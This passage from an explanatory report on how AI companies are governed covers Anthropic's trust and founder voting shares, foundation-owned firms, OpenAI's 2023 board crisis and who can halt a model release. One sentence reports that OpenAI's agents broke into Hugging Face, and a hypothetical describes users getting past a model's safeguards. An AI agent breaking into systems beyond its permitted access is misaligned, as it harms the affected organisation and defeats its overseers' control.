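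While the seat was empty, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three who were not, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. The trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted him for several months, though nobody has suggested that they wanted to. Because the trust's only real power is to fill four seats, it should fill them quickly.

### How the trust can lose its power

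A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who designed the trust called this a failsafe and set thresholds that rise as the trust gains seats. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online essay written before the listing, objected that outsiders could not judge the trust without knowing those thresholds. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, and loops urged Anthropic to release it and a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust's choice of directors.

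An earlier version of the company's charter, described in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, required at least 75% of the board to approve any change to the provisions on the trust. On a board of seven, that means six votes, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to agree.

The listing changed the balance of control again. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first draft of Anthropic's registration document left control with the trust, and a later draft added the Founder LLC's 50.1% of the general votes. The newsletter writer thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees vote on such matters through a special class of shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The writer also reads the filing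 to mean that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

This makes the trust weaker against the founders but safer from everyone else. Before the listing, a coalition of large investors could in principle have gathered the votes to remove it. Now such a coalition would also have to win over the founders, who have spent years defending the arrangement. Stokel-Walker calls any change to the structure "wickedly tricky" for this reason. But if Dario Amodei and the trustees disagreed about whether a model was safe, he and his co-founders would be the most likely people to try to overrule them, and he would have a good chance of winning the staff's support, as OpenAI's chief executive did in 2023.

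### Objections to the trust, and replies

The founders chose the first trustees, and that choice can shape the trust long after those trustees leave, because people tend to pick successors who think as they do. The company also has a say in choosing successors. One can reply that only the founders had reason to set up a trust, and that a retired central banker and an astrophysicist owe them nothing. Cuéllar's move is harder to defend. He left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, so he now works for the chief executive of a company whose directors he helped choose. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with Anthropic in the hope of a job. But trustees' lack of a financial stake is a weaker safeguard if they may later get a well-paid job at the company, and a ban on hiring them for two years after they leave would be only a small burden on it.

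Outsiders could also choose the board of a controlling foundation or trust. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the Danish brewer, has had a board of five scholars since the brewery's founder, J. C. Jacobsen, set it up in 1876. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects them from among its members. An academy has blind spots too, and its members may know little about beer or AI, but this arrangement prevents the brewery's managers from quietly influencing who is chosen.

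No public record shows the trustees disagreeing with Anthropic. When the company dropped its promise to pause training in February 2026, its rules called for the board to consult the trust, but there is no public account of what the trustees advised. Defenders can plausibly say that good guardians settle matters in private and that a trust that picks sensible directors will seldom need to fight them, but the same could be said of a trust that did nothing. It would therefore help to have a short yearly statement listing the questions on which the company consulted the trustees and where it departed from their advice.

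The trustees answer to very few people. The lawyers explained that, under the trust agreement, the company can go to court to enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The agreement does not give the public this right, although the trust's purpose is to benefit the public in the long term. OpenAI's design is better in this respect because two attorneys general supervise the Foundation, and one of them has the right to regular meetings. But an elected official may want things from an AI company that have nothing to do with its mission.

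The trust's five part-time trustees may not understand the risks they are asked to advise on. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields the trustees should cover, but none of the four trustees in October had made a career in it, and thezvi judged that the trust looks like a good governance body and not a safety body. The trustees' experience may be enough for choosing directors, which calls for judgment about people, but it is less useful for the trust's other task of advising on risks. According to loops, the company must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and trustees with no safety expert among them would have to get advice quickly.

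Kevin Frazier's remark that the trust is a gamble on five people's character applies to any small body with final authority. A larger body, longer terms or published reasons would make the outcome depend less on the character of a few people. But character cannot be the whole problem, because similar bodies have controlled other companies for a century, and some of the results are known.

### Companies that foundations own

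Most of the evidence comes from northern Europe, partly because of American tax law. In 1969 Congress barred private foundations from holding more than about 20% of a business, in part because foundation managers were neglecting charity to run companies. OpenAI's nonprofit is exempt from that limit because it counts as a public charity. In Denmark, foundations control several of the country's largest companies, including Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

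*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-controlled companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than the others, and better on some measures. Economists had expected such companies to do badly because no owner gets rich by monitoring the managers. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, changed their managers less often and survived longer. *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (Børsting and Thomsen, 2017) found that they also had better reputations and kept their employees longer.

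These results are evidence against the fear that a company without profit-seeking owners must decay. They are weaker evidence that foundation ownership causes companies to do well, because founders tend to give foundations healthy companies, and a family that makes such a gift may have run the business unusually well. None of the studies measured whether foundation owners stop a product that might hurt outsiders.

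Danish research bears directly on OpenAI's shared directors. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned companies in Denmark between 2003 and 2008 and found that those with more distance between the foundation's board and the company's management were more profitable. They argued that a more distant board sees the company as an outside owner would, through its results rather than its managers' daily concerns. Denmark's code for such foundations also recommends that their directors stay off the boards of the companies the foundations control, except for wholly owned holding companies, and a foundation that does otherwise must explain why.

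A public authority also supervises Danish foundations. It must approve any change of purpose and can dismiss a director who fails in the job. The Danish record is therefore evidence in favor of supervised guardians, a description that fits the Foundation better than Anthropic's trust.

Novo Nordisk's foundation used this power in 2025. It holds roughly 28% of the company's shares, close to the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, but about 77% of the votes. After the company lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs and its share price collapsed, the foundation backed the removal of the chief executive. That October, it disagreed with the board over how quickly to replace directors. The chair and six other independent directors left, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, took over as chair of the company's board. A foundation can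 evidently act fast and overrule an independent board, but this one did so to rescue the business, and no one could stop it from putting its own chair in charge of both bodies.

Among older companies, Bosch, the German engineering group, has the governance structure closest to Anthropic's. A charity owns about 94% of its shares, while a separate trust company with almost no financial stake casts about 93% of the votes. The people running the trust company had no profit to gain from cheating on diesel emissions tests, but they were far removed from the engineers, and the separation did not keep Bosch out of the diesel scandal. In 2019 German prosecutors fined the company €90 million for failing to supervise staff who had supplied engine software that carmakers used to cheat on the tests.

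The United States has less experience with this kind of control, but the chocolate maker Hershey is an example of what happens when trustees mistake their task. Hershey is controlled by a trust that exists to fund a school for poor children. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company to diversify the trust's investments, and Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect the town that depended on the company. The trustees gave up the sale, and most of them soon left. An outside official had corrected them within months, which nobody could do as readily at Anthropic.

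### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is an example of how an owner and a guardian behave when their goals conflict. When Unilever bought the company for $326 million in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand. The board chose most of its own members and could sue in the company's name. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and chose the chief executive after consulting the board.

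The two sides managed to work together for most of two decades, until Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. American states with laws against boycotts of Israel began to sell their Unilever shares or bonds. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, which kept selling ice cream in the territories. The independent board sued, and in August a federal judge refused to block the sale because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The parties settled that December.

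In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza, and the following March it said that Unilever had removed the chief executive over the brand's activism. Unilever rejected the accusations. At the end of 2025 the ice cream business became a separate company, Magnum, which introduced a nine-year limit for members of the independent board. The limit disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and other long-serving members. Magnum presented the limit as good governance after an audit found faults at the brand's charitable foundation, while Mittal saw it as an attempt to destroy the board's authority.

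Ben & Jerry's independent board had a written mission, members it had chosen itself and the right to go to court, but it could not dismiss the chief executive or keep an asset that Unilever wanted to sell. When the mission became expensive, Unilever acted first and the judge ruled afterwards. That order of events matters even if Unilever was right in the dispute, because an AGI developer could release a model over its guardians' objections within days, likely before a court ruled.

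A paper that Fortune described in June 2026 compares OpenAI's guardian with the board of Ben & Jerry's. It concludes that Anthropic's model is better but has not solved the underlying tension. The difference it stresses is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the arrangement. Investors with this lawful way out may be less tempted to withhold money from the guardian or harass it than investors who cannot remove it.

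At both AI companies, the Foundation or the trust can replace the directors, who can in turn dismiss the chief executive. The Ben & Jerry's board had no such power. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to Ben & Jerry's in one respect, because its safety committee belongs to the Foundation and its right to approve the company's safety decisions rests on a contract between the two, as the Ben & Jerry's board's rights did. If the company broke that contract, the Foundation would have to sue it or dismiss its directors, most of whom also sit on the Foundation's board.

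## Control by founders or by shareholders

Anthropic's founders share control with a trust. SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet have no trust or foundation above them, so only the founders' votes keep ordinary shareholders from choosing the board. Whoever elects the directors can protect a leader, whether that leader delays a dangerous model or ignores the danger.

### How founders outvote the owners

Founders usually keep control through dual-class shares, which give them more votes per share than the public gets. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders' shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of such a company and holds all the ten-vote shares. The founder's share of the votes is then:

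10*s* ÷ (1 + 9*s*)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs only one-eleventh of the company, about 9.1%, to hold half the votes. By the same calculation, Zuckerberg's 13.4% of Meta gives him 60.7% of the votes, close to the 60.6% that CNA reports. His ten-vote shares become one-vote shares when he sells them, so he would lose his majority if he sold about a third of them.

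Meta's new non-voting shares weaken that link. In January 2027 every shareholder will receive one for each share held, so half of each stake will carry no votes. If Zuckerberg could sell all his non-voting shares, he would own 6.7% of Meta and still cast 60.6% of the votes. His agreement with the company lets him sell a fifth of them at once, which would reduce his ownership to about 12.1%. Restrictions on the rest are meant to stop him from cashing out without giving up votes.

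Google distributed non-voting shares in 2014 after settling a lawsuit over the plan. The settlement required it to compensate holders if these shares traded more than 1% below the voting ones, and in 2015 it owed $522 million. Investors evidently valued the votes, even though the founders could outvote them. In recent years Larry Page has held about 27% of Alphabet's votes and Sergey Brin about 25%.

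Musk's position at SpaceX is stronger than any of these. He held roughly 85% of the votes, and the one-vote shares that SpaceX sold in June, about 4% of the company, could have lowered that only slightly. He moved SpaceX's legal home to Texas two weeks after a Delaware judge struck down his Tesla pay package, which Delaware's Supreme Court later restored. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3%, before they can sue on its behalf. At SpaceX's offering price, 3% of the company was worth about $53 billion.

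### One share with 50.1% of the votes

Anthropic's founders had begun preparing their own special shares by August 2026, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan. Palantir, a data analysis company, has a special share that raises its three founders' combined vote to just under half of the total.

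Anthropic's version gives its founders more control. The Founder LLC's single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but has no claim on profits, and the founders also vote their ordinary shares. Because the percentage is fixed, selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute it (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

Each of the seven founders has one vote inside the LLC, and a majority decides how to vote the Class F share. That vote determines the election of three of the seven directors, as well as the outcome of shareholder proposals and shareholder votes on mergers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report, says that two of the three directors are Dario and Daniela Amodei. But in Delaware the board normally has to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it, and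 the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. A buyer would therefore usually have to win over both the founders and the directors elected by the trust.

The LLC has no say over the trust's four seats, does not run the company and can't dismiss the chief executive.

A founder leaves the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The majority is counted among the remaining members, so it takes four votes out of seven, three out of five, or two out of three. The special share begins to lose its power only when two or fewer founders or their successors are left. The share has no expiry date, and the founders are in their thirties and forties.

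If the members cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the ordinary Class A shares, according to Popular AI. For example, if one founder had left and the other six split three to three, the Class A holders would decide the matter, giving public shareholders a power they otherwise lack.

KSL reports that Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups with three-year terms once the special share is gone. Shareholders would then need at least two annual meetings to replace most of the directors they elect.

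### The same vote at four companies

Suppose a shareholder proposes that the company publish a list of every model it released over its safety staff's objections. Every public shareholder votes for the proposal, and the founders oppose it.

| Company | Who votes against | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Founder LLC's special share only | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Anthropic | The Founder LLC and all seven founders' own shares | 38.7% | 61.3% |
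| Anthropic | The Founder LLC after a 4–3 split, and the four founders' own shares | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | 48% | 52% |
| Alphabet | Page alone | 73% | 27% |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 39.4% | 60.6% |
| SpaceX | Musk | 15% | 85% |

The Anthropic figures are based on Financial Express's report that each founder has 1.6% of the total votes through ordinary shares. Amazon and Google do not appear because strategic partners' shares carry no votes.

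The proposal fails in every case but one. At Alphabet, Brin could vote his 25% against his co-founder, and the public shareholders would then decide the result. At Anthropic, three dissenting founders could vote only their ordinary shares, about 4.8% of the votes, because a majority of the LLC casts all of its 50.1%. Brin therefore has more power to defeat his co-founder than three of Anthropic's founders have to defeat the other four.

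Even a successful proposal of this kind would usually only advise the board.

### The case for founder control

Founders may understand their technology much better than investors do. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's seven founders, leads its research on what happens inside AI models, so he can judge a worrying test result himself. A fund manager would mostly see the revenue lost to a delay. This argument for founder control is weaker at Meta and SpaceX, where the controlling founder is known for social networks or rockets and depends on others to interpret the tests.

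Founders can also turn down profitable business without fear of dismissal. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its search results in China and lost much of its business there. Brin had reportedly pushed for the change over the objections of the chief executive, Eric Schmidt. Directors elected by ordinary shareholders might have made the same choice, but they would have had to worry more about being re-elected.

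Anthropic says in its filing that it chose not to develop commercially attractive image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in the company's systems (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders showed this restraint before they had the special share, so it is evidence of their intentions but not of what the extra votes add. The votes should matter most in a bad year, which Anthropic has not yet had as a listed company.

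The best-known example of a founder waiting out a bad year is Meta in 2022. Its shares fell more than 20% in one day, to about $100, after the company said it would keep spending heavily on virtual reality. Reuters Breakingviews' *Zuckerberg motivates supervoting stock resistance* used the fall to argue against shares with extra votes, like Mark Zuckerberg's. By October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California* (2026), the price had risen more than 1,700% from its $38 listing price, to nearly seven times its level after the one-day fall. If all shares had carried equal votes, shareholders might have removed Zuckerberg before the price recovered.

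However, he also gave investors much of what they wanted, cutting about 21,000 jobs within months, and the virtual reality division's losses eventually exceeded $70 billion. The recovery shows that a founder's patience can benefit shareholders, but not that his original plan was right or that he would have been equally patient about a safety problem.

A founder's votes can also protect a company from being sold. If ordinary shareholders controlled Anthropic, a rival could buy the company by offering them a high price, then end its safety policies. Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges that the founders' votes could make an unwanted takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

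### The case for shareholder control

A founder who was the right leader at 30 may be the wrong one at 50 if he falls ill, stops listening to criticism or becomes attached to a failing plan. If he controls the votes, no one can replace him against his will. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, explained in 2022 that investors accept poor voting rights when a company is doing well. Liberal.gr's *Γιατί ο Ζούκερμπεργκ δεν μπορεί να απολυθεί από Διευθύνων Σύμβουλος της Meta* quotes him as adding that if they later become unhappy, they can only sell. People whose pension money follows a stock index can't easily sell. Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index 15 trading days after listing, according to The Tech Portal, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares.

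Where every share carries one vote, shareholders can sometimes make a company take a neglected risk seriously. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a hedge fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, persuaded larger investors to elect three of its candidates to the board over the company's handling of climate change. Shareholders cannot force such a change at Meta. In 2024 a proposal that Meta report on its progress in protecting children won more than half of the votes that management did not control, by its sponsors' count, and still failed. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised such issues at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times. Adopting the proposal might not have prevented the harm, but shareholders had identified a risk that proved expensive.

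The ExxonMobil and Meta cases also show the limits of the argument. Engine No. 1 told investors that ExxonMobil's strategy was bad for returns, and the company has since expanded its oil production. Shareholders have a reason to act when a harm will eventually cost the company money, but much less reason to pay to prevent a rare disaster whose victims could never collect compensation from it. Shareholders of AGI developers would probably lose patience with a cautious chief executive sooner than with a reckless one.

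Investors sometimes force out a founder without having the votes to do so. In 2017 five large investors pressed Travis Kalanick, who controlled Uber with his allies, until he resigned. Two years later Adam Neumann stepped down at WeWork, an office-rental company, after its planned listing collapsed and it urgently needed cash. His shares had carried twenty votes each when the company filed to go public.

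Anthropic could face similar pressure. Its cash at the end of September, plus the roughly $105 billion it then raised from the offering and a private share sale to business partners, covers only about a quarter of its purchase and lease commitments. Revenue should pay for much of the rest, but if growth slowed, the founders would need new money from the same investors they can outvote. *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a *New York Times* report published in *The Irish Times*, predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience.

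### What Meta's directors could get from Zuckerberg

In 2026, Meta's board had a chance to bargain with the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars for AI, starting as early as that autumn, and Zuckerberg would not support a large share sale that reduced his control. California was also about to vote on a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, and in September Zuckerberg told the board that he planned to put his Palo Alto house up for sale.

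Mark Zuckerberg warned Meta's directors that selling shares to pay California's proposed wealth tax could reduce his votes to about 53%, which would still be a majority, according to JawaPos' *Zuckerberg Pertimbangkan Tinggalkan California karena Pajak Kekayaan, Meta Siapkan Saham Baru* (2026), an Indonesian account of Fortune's reporting. The bill could have been unusually large because, as Fox (2026) noted in *Proposed Billionaire Tax Exposes Dual-Share Racket*, the proposed law presumed that people owned at least as much of a company as they controlled in votes. Zuckerberg would therefore have been taxed on 60.6% of Meta instead of 13.4%, and the tax would have come to about 23% of the value of his actual shares.

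A special committee of directors negotiated with Zuckerberg for months. It proposed that his ten-vote shares become ordinary ones if he died, became disabled, left the company or sold more than half of his holding. He refused, and the directors discussed resigning if they could not reach a compromise with him. He eventually agreed to limits on selling his new shares and promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years. *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* (Méndez, 2026) reports that the committee considered it "critically important" that he stay in charge.

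The committee could offer him its approval, which would generally protect the deal from a court's review of its fairness, but it could not impose expiry terms, because those would have needed his votes.

### Whether seven colleagues check each other

Control by a group of founders offers protection that control by one founder cannot. If Dario Amodei became reckless or seriously ill, four of his co-founders could elect a different director to his board seat at the next election. Nobody at Meta could outvote Zuckerberg in the same situation, and his heirs might inherit his control because the committee failed to secure conversion of his shares at his death.

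The group has also shown that it can break with a leader. Its members left OpenAI together in 2020, giving up senior jobs at a leading laboratory. They have stayed united in the five years since they founded Anthropic, and some have known each other for more than a decade. Their unity could mean that they settle disagreements well, or that they rarely disagree about anything important.

The rules discourage open dissent. A founder who resigns over a release loses her vote in the LLC, so the strongest protest available to her gives more power to the founders she opposes. If three dissenters left, the remaining four would hold the same 50.1%, and any three of them could direct it. The Amodei siblings need only two of the other five founders to form a majority. The founders also work at a company that one of them runs, so a co-founder who votes against the siblings has to go on working with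 them.

Membership in the LLC depends on the filing, not on how long someone has worked at Anthropic. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann is not a member, although he joined in January 2021 and, according to the prospectus, is often called a co-founder.

Seven people who chose each other are therefore better at checking one person's sudden change than at catching a mistake they all share. If all seven believed that Anthropic had to release a model quickly to stay ahead of a careless rival, seven votes instead of one would make little difference. Giving an outsider a vote in the LLC might help, as might letting a founder who resigns over safety keep her vote for a year.

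### What research says about founders' votes over time

Studies of American dual-class companies generally find that investors value them less the more founders' share of the votes exceeds their share of ownership. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that companies were worth more when insiders owned more of them and less when insiders had more votes. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that where the gap between votes and ownership was wider, chief executives received higher pay and were more likely to make acquisitions that lowered the company's value.

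*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that dual-class companies were worth more than similar companies with one class of shares when they listed, but that this advantage had disappeared six to nine years later. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) found that dual-class companies also fell behind on profit margins, productivity and innovation as they aged.

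One explanation is that a founder's special knowledge matters most when a company is young, but his control continues as it ages. The averages hide large exceptions. By 2026, Google had been listed for 22 years and Meta for 14, and both were among the most valuable companies in the world after growing under their founders' control. Founders also decide whether to create shares that keep them in control, so confident founders with good companies may do so more often. The studies measure only the effect on shareholders, so a fall in value counts the same whether the founder wasted money on a hobby or spent it on protecting the public.

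Investor bodies have mostly settled on expiry dates for unequal voting rights as a compromise. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds and other investors, prefers one vote per share. In 2018 it asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require newly listed companies with unequal votes to end them within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to extend them. Neither exchange adopted the rule. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises funds on how to vote, generally recommends voting against directors of companies that have unequal votes without a reasonable expiry date. S&P Dow Jones Indices stopped admitting companies with several share classes to the S&P 500 in 2017 but reversed the policy in 2023. Companies had little reason to change. According to Reuters Breakingviews, 46% of technology companies that listed in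 2022 had dual-class shares, up from 15% in 2012.

A seven-year limit at Anthropic would end the founders' special votes in November 2033. Supporters of founder control could reasonably object that AI may be far more dangerous by then, and that ordinary shareholders would gain power when restraint mattered most. An expiry clause could instead pass the founders' votes to the trust, or let the special share continue only if both the trust and a majority of outside shareholders approved. Triggers such as death, disability or departure, which Meta's committee proposed, would take almost nothing from a careful founder, because they apply only when the person whose judgment investors trusted is no longer running the company.

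## Whether a board can stop a release or remove a chief executive

A founder who holds most of the votes can replace any director who tries to overrule him. Nobody had that power over OpenAI's directors when they dismissed Altman in November 2023. They had the legal right to dismiss him, and no one disputed it in court, but they lacked the practical power to keep him out.

A lawyer can find a board's legal rights in statutes, charters and contracts. Its practical power is harder to look up and can disappear over a weekend. To halt a model or dismiss a chief executive and have the decision hold, directors need:

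- information that does not come only from the person they may have to overrule;
- time to act before the model is out or the news has leaked;
- enough expertise to challenge management's reading of a test;
- staff who work for the board, because part-time directors can't investigate a company on their own;
- a decision that survives the reaction of employees, investors and business partners.

### Five days in November 2023

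In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, who was chief executive, Brockman, who was chair, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. Three other directors had left earlier that year and had not been replaced, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo no longer trusted what he told them.

Around noon in California on Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board was dismissing him. The directors also removed Brockman as chair and announced both decisions. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of them only minutes before the public did. Mira Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed him.

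On Saturday, investors pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, about three times its value earlier that year. The dismissal put that deal at risk. Executives asked the directors for examples of Altman's lack of candour but received none. The executives also argued that the directors would breach their duties if they let the company collapse. According to *The New York Times*, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Her argument had some basis in nonprofit law, but it could not have reassured people whose jobs were at risk.

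On Sunday, Altman came to the office on a guest pass to negotiate. Murati now wanted him back too, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

On Monday, employees published their letter, threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Sutskever, who signed it, posted that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The directors reportedly asked Anthropic about a merger, which Dario Amodei declined.

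The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, Taylor and Summers joined the board, and only D'Angelo stayed on from the old one. But the outgoing directors kept Altman and Brockman off the new board and secured an investigation. The employees' share sale went ahead after all.

### Structure, preparation or judgment

One explanation for the board's defeat is that its position was weak from the start. It controlled the company's charter but not what made the company valuable. Engineers could leave for competitors that wanted to hire them, and Microsoft had both a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. If the staff had left, the organisation could have done very little.

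Poor preparation is another explanation. The directors appointed an interim chief executive who changed sides within two days, gave their most important partner almost no warning, and had no plan for the share sale. Toner later said on The TED AI Show that they kept the plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them. That justifies acting without warning, but once the news was out, the directors should not have stayed silent and could have published a page of dated examples of the conduct they objected to. They may have feared lawsuits, or exposing employees who had confided in them, but a board that cannot publish its evidence needs some other way to persuade hundreds of employees.

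The decision may also have been wrong, in which case the revolt corrected a mistake. Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, reportedly said he would leave unless they documented their reasons. But few of the signers had seen the evidence, so they would probably have revolted even if the board had been right.

Poor preparation best explains why the board lost so quickly. Even a well-prepared board might have lost in the end, because Microsoft and Thrive had reasons to want continuity whatever the directors knew. To win, the directors would have had to persuade enough engineers to stay and keep the company running, and they barely tried. The revolt cannot settle whether Altman deserved dismissal.

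A board that dismissed a chief executive today would face most of the same pressures. At a listed company, the share price would also fall within minutes.

A board can stop a release much more easily than it can remove a chief executive. Employees have to wait after a release is stopped, but they don't have to take sides as they would after a dismissal. The directors can also easily reverse the decision if they turn out to be wrong. But a chief executive who stays in office can ask for the same release again a week later, and the directors must be ready to keep refusing.

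### Who decides on a release today

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. For a model that reaches "Critical", it must have safeguards in place during development as well. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, judges the level and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.

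The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. In February, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as able to delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. The California memorandum of October 2025 went further by allowing the committee to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, which matters because managers write them.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Three months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

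Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on releases. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the reports behind the decision. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker, "I don't think I've seen any explicit mandate" for such decisions to go to the board.

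| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model's dangers | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Company staff |
| Approve the release | Chief executive or someone he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy |
| Overrule management | Safety and Security Committee, or the company's board | The board, under ordinary company law |
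| Dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The board |
| Choose the directors | The OpenAI Foundation | The trust (four seats) and shareholders (three seats) |

### One disputed model at both companies

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model in ten days because a competitor is about to release a similar one. The company's safety staff have found that users can get past the model's safeguards and get help attacking hospital computer systems.

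At OpenAI, the staff would report their findings to the Safety Advisory Group, which might recommend a delay. Altman could reject the recommendation, and the framework also allows him to decide without the group. Stopping the release would then depend on the committee hearing of the dispute in time. The committee can demand reports from managers, and Kolter can attend the company's board meetings. But ten days is short for part-time members, who would also have to decide whether the staff's tests were convincing. Christiano could probably judge the tests himself.

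If the committee ordered a halt, Altman would have to comply. If he refused, the Foundation's board could replace the company's directors or go to court, but most of its members are also company directors and would already have let him refuse.

At least under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer could object to the release, but would be objecting to his or her own boss. Employees could report a breach of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the officer could go to the board. The trustees would receive the reports but could not block the release themselves. They could replace directors who ignored the problem, though probably not within ten days.

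The board could instruct Dario Amodei to delay a release. This would take four of its seven votes, and the trust fills four seats, so the directors it chose could act without the founders' support. If he defied them, they could dismiss him as chief executive, but he would probably stay on the board, because the founders' votes decide his seat. The directors would then meet regularly with him and his sister, and they would have to convince staff who may well prefer him.

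OpenAI's design is better for stopping the release of a single model, because a named committee has explicit power to do so without threatening anyone's job. Anthropic's is better if the dispute becomes a fight over who runs the company, because the people who choose most of its directors own no shares in it and do not sit on its board. Both designs depend on a safety employee warning a director before the launch.

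### What safety frameworks tell outsiders about boards

Most developers have published less than this about how their boards would intervene. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to publish one.

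The researchers drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (its framework does not mention the criterion) to 100% (its framework meets the highest standard). One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three headings, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

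Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, and OpenAI scored 33%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

One criterion was whether a board committee oversees risk. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received safety reports but had no designated risk committee at the time. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. Companies are evidently more willing to explain how they decide whether to release a model than who could overrule that decision, since ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for describing their release decisions.

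Google DeepMind's framework became less specific about who would review a dangerous model. An earlier version named three internal councils, and the later one referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

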